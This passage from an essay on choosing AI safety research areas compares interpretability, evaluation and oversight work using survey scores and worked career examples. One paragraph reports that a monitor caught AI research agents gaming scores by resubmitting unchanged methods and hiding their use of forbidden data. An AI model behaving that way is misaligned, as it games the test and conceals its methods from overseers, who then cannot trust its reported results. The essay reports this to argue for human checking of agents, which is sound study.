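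Interpretability areas ranked both high and low. Research on how language models reason internally came 12th, and all three people who rated its importance gave it the maximum. Applied interpretability came 13th with a score of 17.5, not far behind the evaluation areas, which scored between 18.6 and 20.2. Feature and circuit analysis, which is close to the core of the ambitious programme, scored 10.9. Respondents disagreed about it more than about almost any other area, so some must have rated it highly. The two-year limit also puts work that needs ten years at a disadvantage.

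Debate, Ruth's main example of oversight work, came only 32nd. Respondents thought it nearly as important as applied interpretability but were less confident that $10 million would advance it much. Its score is 18% lower than applied interpretability's, a small difference compared with the fourfold difference in the number of people. The two differences shouldn't simply be multiplied, because someone who says extra money would achieve little may already be allowing for how many people work on the problem.

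The survey left out governance, and it asked respondents to judge the effect of more money rather than of another researcher. Five of the 31 people who favoured preparing for dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent, which is probably less true after two years of rapidly growing budgets. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a later ranking that covers only AI security, also favours practical work. It places shared resources, ways of assessing systems and incident response procedures among the most cost-effective priorities, while many of the most important ones need governments or large institutions to act.

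### What AI agents leave for people

AI agents can now do some of this research, which changes what another person adds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of Claude agents ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again.

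For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours designing a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans achieved 20%. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

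The contest was unequal because the researchers submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents are useful because they can make many attempts cheaply. Running the AI costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents cost about $960 for two days, not counting the chips they train on. One researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

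Agents can also do some oversight research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents outperformed human researchers, reaching 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

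In the model, such agents add to *n*. If they do the work of 900 people on the measurable problems of an area with 100 researchers, one more person working on those problems adds 1/1,000 of *w* instead of 1/100. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Building good measures of bad behaviour is evaluation work, so this division of labour favours people who can do it.

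People also have to check the agents. A monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had hidden their use of forbidden data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, stresses the need for tools that let people inspect what agents did and judge whether the results are useful.

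Choosing research directions is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

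A reader of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model couldn't search the web and did little reasoning before it answered. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, so human judgment isn't a very consistent standard. But it seems better than the models' judgment for now, which makes people who can choose good problems scarcer than people who can run experiments.

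### A newcomer, a specialist and a research lead

Amir, who has just finished an interpretability fellowship, would lose little by changing direction. Suppose he would be equally good in each area and would need three months of the next five years to catch up if he switched. Based on the staff list, his work would be worth 16% more in evaluations than in interpretability. Based on the papers, it would be worth almost four times as much in oversight as in interpretability. With η at 0.375, these gains fall to 2% and 60%. He should therefore apply to oversight programmes first, but also to the others, since applying takes little effort and many applicants are about as good as he is.

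He should be much more careful about joining an oversight group that has nobody to supervise him. In the earlier example, a junior did 3 units of good with a supervisor and 1 without, so lacking one cuts his advantage in oversight to a third. That leaves him 27% ahead in the logarithmic model and 47% behind in the other. A supervised place in evaluations or interpretability is safer. Wherever he goes, he should learn to build tests and check agents' results.

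Ruth has more to lose. If she would be 90% as productive in evaluations and would need four months to retrain, the move gains 2% over five years, which is far too little to justify it. She should still take a particular vacancy if the evaluation group has searched for months without filling it and the interpretability team has a good runner-up. If she would be 70% as productive in oversight and would lose a year, her work would be worth 2.2 times as much in the logarithmic model but 6% less with η at 0.375, so the case for moving there depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured.

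She might gain more by changing problems within interpretability. If the survey's scores are roughly accurate, moving from circuit analysis to applied interpretability would make her work about 60% more valuable, with hardly any retraining. The scores come from only a handful of people, but the move is easy to reverse. If she already does applied work, she should probably stay unless one of the other groups can't fill its post without her.

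Whether Helen, who runs an interpretability team, should move to oversight depends mainly on who would replace her. She does 6 units of good through her own research and adds 12 by supervising six juniors. Suppose she could lead an oversight group, also with six juniors, but would be half as effective there. She would do 36 units of good in the logarithmic model or about 15 in the other. If nobody can take over her present team, moving loses the 18 units she does now, for a net gain of 18 or a net loss of about 3. If a deputy can supervise the juniors equally well, moving loses only the 6 units from her own research, and there is a net gain in both models.

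Helen can also stay and change what her team works on. If all seven of them now study circuits and she moves them to applied problems, a 60% improvement would raise their combined output of 24 units a year by about 14, far more than Ruth could add by changing her own work. Nobody on the team would have to look for a new job or supervisor.
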